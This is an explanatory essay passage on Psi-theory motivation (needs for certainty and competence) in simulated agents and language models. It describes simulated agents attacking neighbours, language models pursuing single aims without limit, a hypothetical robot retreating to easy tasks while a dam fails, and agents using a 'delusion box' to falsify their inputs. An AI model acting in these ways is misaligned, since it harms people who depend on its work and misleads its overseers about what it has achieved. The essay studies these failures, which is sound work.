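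Dörner and colleagues find the phases of Ψ's life "very human", and say that people go through the same phases when they enter an unfamiliar situation. They base this on how plausible the behaviour looks, and propose a stricter test that would put people and a group of Ψs into the same world, then compare their errors and how long they take to avoid danger. The Ψs would differ in personality, depending on how much a success raises competence and how much a failure lowers it. With large rises and small falls, Ψ is little affected by failures and keeps trying. The equivalent settings for certainty, a high gain and a low loss, let an agent increase its certainty overall by confusing itself.

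### Agents that settled down to talk

Volkmer and Alsabah ran many Psi agents on a map of hexagonal tiles. Two groups had home areas at opposite ends, and food appeared at random between them. Each agent had five needs: avoiding pain (weight 3), energy (weight 2), and affiliation (the company of others), certainty and competence (weight 1 each). They ran three scenarios nine times each, one with a single group and two with rival groups.

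At the start the agents knew nothing about the map. In some runs they were short of certainty and competence, and they explored. Later most of them settled into a pattern in which two agents that got on well stayed near a food source and exchanged information, usually about places on the map, until one got hungry. The hungry agent went to eat, its friend followed, and then they resumed the exchange.

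Talking was popular because it served affiliation, certainty and competence at once. In this simulation, the strength of a motive depends on the sum, over all needs, of

weighted shortage × expected satisfaction.

(The agent then adds any urgency and multiplies the result by a measure of its competence.) Suppose an agent is short by 0.2 of each of the three needs. If exploring would restore 0.3 of certainty and 0.1 of competence, its sum is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08. If talking would restore 0.2 of all three, its sum is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. Exploring restores more certainty, but the agent would choose it only if its certainty were more than 0.6 below target.

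The information exchanged need not be new. In each exchange, the two agents share what they associate with ten random tiles, and friends who have done this many times can have little left to tell each other. Volkmer and Alsabah describe no rule that makes a repeated exchange less satisfying. Their agents therefore have a certainty urge that familiar events can satisfy, and they behaved much as the case for bounded urges predicts.

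However, the study wasn't designed to test this. Volkmer and Alsabah plot the number of attacks in blocks of 500 time steps, but they report the choice of activities only as totals for a whole run of 5,000 steps. These totals show that exchanging information about places was by far the most common social activity, but not whether exploration levelled off, or how quickly.

The agents also moved around more when a second group was present, mainly to find food and avoid their opponents rather than out of curiosity. An agent with a full certainty tank would have had the same reasons to move.

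Volkmer and Alsabah couldn't explain why the agents preferred to exchange information about places when information about other agents would have satisfied them about equally well. The programmers had written every available activity. If several activities satisfy a need equally well, the level of the need is little help in predicting which one an agent will choose, and this becomes a serious problem when one of the activities is harmful.

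### Why some agents attacked their neighbours

In other runs the agents began by attacking members of their own group. They had enough certainty but wanted competence, and a successful attack gave the largest competence reward in the simulation. Attackers lost affiliation, however, and victims sometimes fought back. Most of the agents soon turned to healing one another, and violence became rare.

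The published formula explains why they attacked first and stopped afterwards. Suppose an agent is short of competence by 0.2, and an attack would raise competence by 0.5 but lower affiliation by 0.5. If its affiliation tank is full, the shortage of affiliation is zero, so the expected loss is multiplied by zero. The attack scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as if it cost nothing. Once an attack has emptied half the affiliation tank, another one scores

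0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15.

The agent therefore has no reason to protect what it has until it has lost some of it. This fault comes from how the formula treats losses, and need-based agents don't have to share it. An agent that compared its total shortage before and after the attack would have avoided the attack, because the total, using squared shortages, would have risen from 0.04 to 0.25.

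The certainty urge also led to violence. In the scenarios with rival groups, attacking a disliked outsider rewarded the attacker with a lot of certainty and reduced its affiliation only slightly. The attackers were usually lone agents with a strong need for certainty and competence. When others repeatedly rejected an agent's company, it also lost certainty and competence, and it sometimes attacked them.

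How often the groups fought depended heavily on their initial opinions of each other. On a scale from −1 to 1, agents' initial opinion of outsiders was about −0.9 in the most hostile scenario and about −0.5 in the milder one. The milder scenario had far fewer attacks and more friendships between the groups, although the needs and their weights were the same. Even in the most hostile scenario, the groups mostly left each other alone.

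The simulation is evidence that certainty and competence can lead to violence while every urge stays within its limits, but not that they naturally do so, because the rewards for attacking came from the programmers. Dörner and colleagues expect Ψ to behave similarly when an obstacle blocks its way to water. If its competence is too low for calm investigation but too high for retreat, it attacks the obstacle, partly to learn about it and partly to have an effect.

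### Language models with a target to hold

Language models can plan much better than these agents, and researchers can test whether a model holds a quantity at a target by describing the task in text. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced simple grid worlds for testing AI agents on this kind of balance. Some of the objectives are bounded, like an animal's need for food, and some of the worlds contain several agents.

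Researchers had mostly discussed runaway maximisation as a problem of reinforcement learning. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) examines whether it still matters for language models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that it does, with models systematically pursuing a single aim without limit when the task called for balance or restraint.

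Suppose a model has to keep a tank at 10 units, and the tank loses 1 unit per step. Adding 1 unit per step keeps it there. If the model adds 2, the tank will hold 110 units after 100 steps. A score that penalised only shortages would count this as a success, so the test has to penalise surpluses too.

A Psi agent's certainty urge can't fail in quite this way, because the program calculates the urge from the level of the tank, and a full tank makes it zero. A language model has only a description of the target and must apply it correctly at every step. It might overshoot because it has lost track of the numbers or because its training has made it favour larger quantities. A calculator could help with the first problem but not the second.

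The failures matter most for designs that combine Psi-style needs with a language model. In Mikeda and Goertzel's ResearchAgent, for example, the needs could have sensible targets, yet nearly all the actions the language model suggests could involve gathering more of something. The tests in *BioBlue* predate the strongest models of late 2026, though, and newer models may hold a target better.

### People who retreat to what they do well

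Dörner's group has also studied people who had to manage simulated towns and regions. Some of them left the main problem for a small part of it that they knew well, where they could complete one manageable task after another. Meck calls this "horizontal flight" and defines it as happening regardless of how much those tasks matter. In "vertical flight", people retreat into abstract plans or an idealised picture of how things should end up.

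These are two of about 60 kinds of unhelpful behaviour that Meck collects from the group's research. The list shows that people behave in these ways, but not how many do. In Meck's own five trials, participants managed a community of farmers or gold miners for 18 simulated years. Meck describes how ten of them behaved and distinguishes seven patterns. One recurring tendency in these patterns is to evade the problem by retreating to a refuge.

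According to Meck, this retreat happens because almost any success relieves a lack of competence, whereas sleep, for example, doesn't relieve hunger. Someone who can't solve a mathematical problem can spend the evening with a friend and feel capable again. Dörner calls such activities substitute worlds, and his examples include collecting stamps and breeding ornamental fish.

Bach's rule for choosing between motives, which multiplies an urge by the sum of general and specific competence, produces the same behaviour. Suppose someone needs a job and keeps fish. Their urge to find a job is 0.6, and their specific competence at finding one is 0.1. Their urge to look after the fish is 0.3, and their specific competence at that is 0.9. If their general competence is 0.2, finding a job scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and looking after the fish scores 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33, so they look after the fish. If their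 general competence is 0.9, the scores are 0.60 and 0.54, so they look for a job. People are therefore most likely to avoid an important problem when they have the least confidence.

Meck regards this as rational from the person's point of view, because someone who loses all confidence stops acting and then has no successes to restore it. A few successes with the fish may give a person enough confidence to start looking for a job again. But the person can also stay with the substitute and neglect the original problem, because only the substitute keeps supplying successes.

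An AI agent with this tendency would probably use few resources, because it would spend its time on easy, familiar tasks. It would also be unreliable at difficult work. A robot sent to repair a dam might spend the day sorting its tools, which would keep its competence tank full even if the dam failed.

Some people persist rather than retreat. In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) analyse a recording of someone thinking aloud while directing simulated fire engines and helicopters. The participant couldn't work out how the helicopters picked up water, became angry, and kept trying different things as the forest burnt. Güss and colleagues interpret this persistence as a sign of the needs for certainty and competence, but it is only one recording, and they use it to illustrate the theory. They also cite two studies by Vollmeyer and Rheinberg, in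 which people's confidence that they would master a complex task, and their fear of being incompetent at it, were good predictors of how much they learnt. This fits Dörner's view that competence affects whether a person investigates or withdraws.

Strong urges may also make people careless. In Psi theory, people and agents think more coarsely the more active their needs are. They mistake similar things for the same thing, make shorter plans and expect too much of those plans. Güss and colleagues predict that people with strong needs for certainty and competence will neglect long-term consequences and side effects. If they are right, a ceiling that keeps an agent's urges weak would limit how hard it tries and also make it more likely to notice side effects, such as its new road cutting off a neighbour's water.

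### A target that stays out of reach

People may not have a fixed target for competence. Meck discusses a model by the psychologist Norbert Bischof in which people have a target for autonomy, which is closely related to competence. Success and the respect of others raise the target, and failure lowers it. A higher target makes people more enterprising and less dependent, which tends to bring more success.

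Meck objects that such a loop would make some people ever more masterful and others ever more submissive, which isn't what we see. People who keep failing also look for other ways to succeed, including the substitute worlds. If their targets could fall without limit, they would become content with failure instead. Meck therefore proposes that the target adjusts to experience but always stays somewhat above the level a person has reached.

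If the target is always 0.1 above the current level, someone at 0.5 aims for 0.6, and after improving to 0.7 aims for 0.8. If the urge is the square of the shortage times a weight of 1, it is 0.01 at every level. The urge is therefore bounded and very weak, but improving never removes it.

Meck's proposal rests on what seems plausible about people in general, not on measurements of anyone's target. But it describes ambitious people rather well, and it suggests that a designer who copied human motivation closely could end up with an agent that never rests. Such an agent might need ever more from the world if competence means growing in skill, but if it means succeeding at tasks, easy ones would be enough.

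### Dull surroundings

A need for certainty could also have the opposite effect, and keep an agent wherever the least happens. Suppose the island robot can sit in a shed with a ticking clock or watch the harbour, where boats come and go. Each correct prediction restores 0.01 of certainty, each surprise removes 0.02, and the tank leaks 0.01 per step. Over ten steps in the shed, ten correct predictions exactly offset the leak. If the robot predicts six events out of ten at the harbour, its certainty changes by

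0.06 − 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.12.

After some practice the agent may predict nine out of ten, and then it loses only 0.03. Even if it knew the harbour perfectly, the harbour would be no better than the shed. People also have some preference for the familiar. Güss and colleagues quote the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who counted a "common preference for familiar rather than unfamiliar things" as part of the need for safety.

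Several parts of Psi theory work against the robot staying in the shed to listen to a clock. The first is that competence decays. Listening to a clock does little to restore it, so it falls until the robot looks for something to do. This decay was enough to make Dörner's steam engine leave its usual route. However, the robot could also restore its competence without leaving the shed, by throwing teacups at the wall.

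Diversive exploration, the search for new uncertainties, gives the robot a reason to go to the harbour if working out the timetable would restore much more certainty than an ordinary prediction. But the robot must have learnt to expect this. A robot that had always been in the shed would never have been rewarded for solving a puzzle, so it would have no reason to look for one. Two robots with identical needs could therefore differ greatly in how much they explored, depending on their earlier surroundings.

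An aversion to needless repetition is the most reliable remedy, since it makes the clock less satisfying. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents lacked this aversion and spent most of their time with the same friend. Volkmer and Alsabah suggest changing the social activities to discourage this, which could also remove what kept the agents in one place.

### Satisfying a need with false information

An agent may not have to find dull surroundings if it can control what it perceives. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent falsify its own inputs. An agent that wants only to predict its inputs correctly could use the box to give itself an input that never changes. The box is of little use to an agent that wants to learn about the real world, because once the agent knows how the box works, it learns nothing from the false inputs.

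A Psi agent that gets full satisfaction from correct predictions resembles the first of these, except that it would need the box only occasionally. It could use the box for a while, leave to refuel, and return when its certainty had leaked away.

False information can satisfy the robot's urges for certainty and competence much better than it can replace fuel. If the robot makes its fuel gauge read full, it will still stop when the tank runs dry. Its certainty, however, depends only on its own records. If its predictions keep coming true according to those records, its certainty stays high until it has to deal with the real world. It may then meet so many surprises that it goes straight back to the box.

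People do something similar without a box. One item on Meck's list is "ballism", in which a person gives an order, doesn't check the outcome, and treats the intended result as a fact. The name refers to a cannonball, which can't be steered after it is fired. For example, someone in charge of a simulated town might order new housing and then regard the housing shortage as solved. Güss and colleagues similarly write that people can satisfy the need for competence by changing "either the environment or ones views of the environment".

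Changing one's beliefs usually takes fewer resources than changing the environment, so a Psi agent that could deceive itself might leave most of the island alone. A designer could prevent this by checking the agent's certainty and competence against what actually happens, for example by testing its predictions on events it can't control. The agent could then satisfy its urges only by actually predicting and acting well, which would make it more useful but also give it more reason to change its environment.
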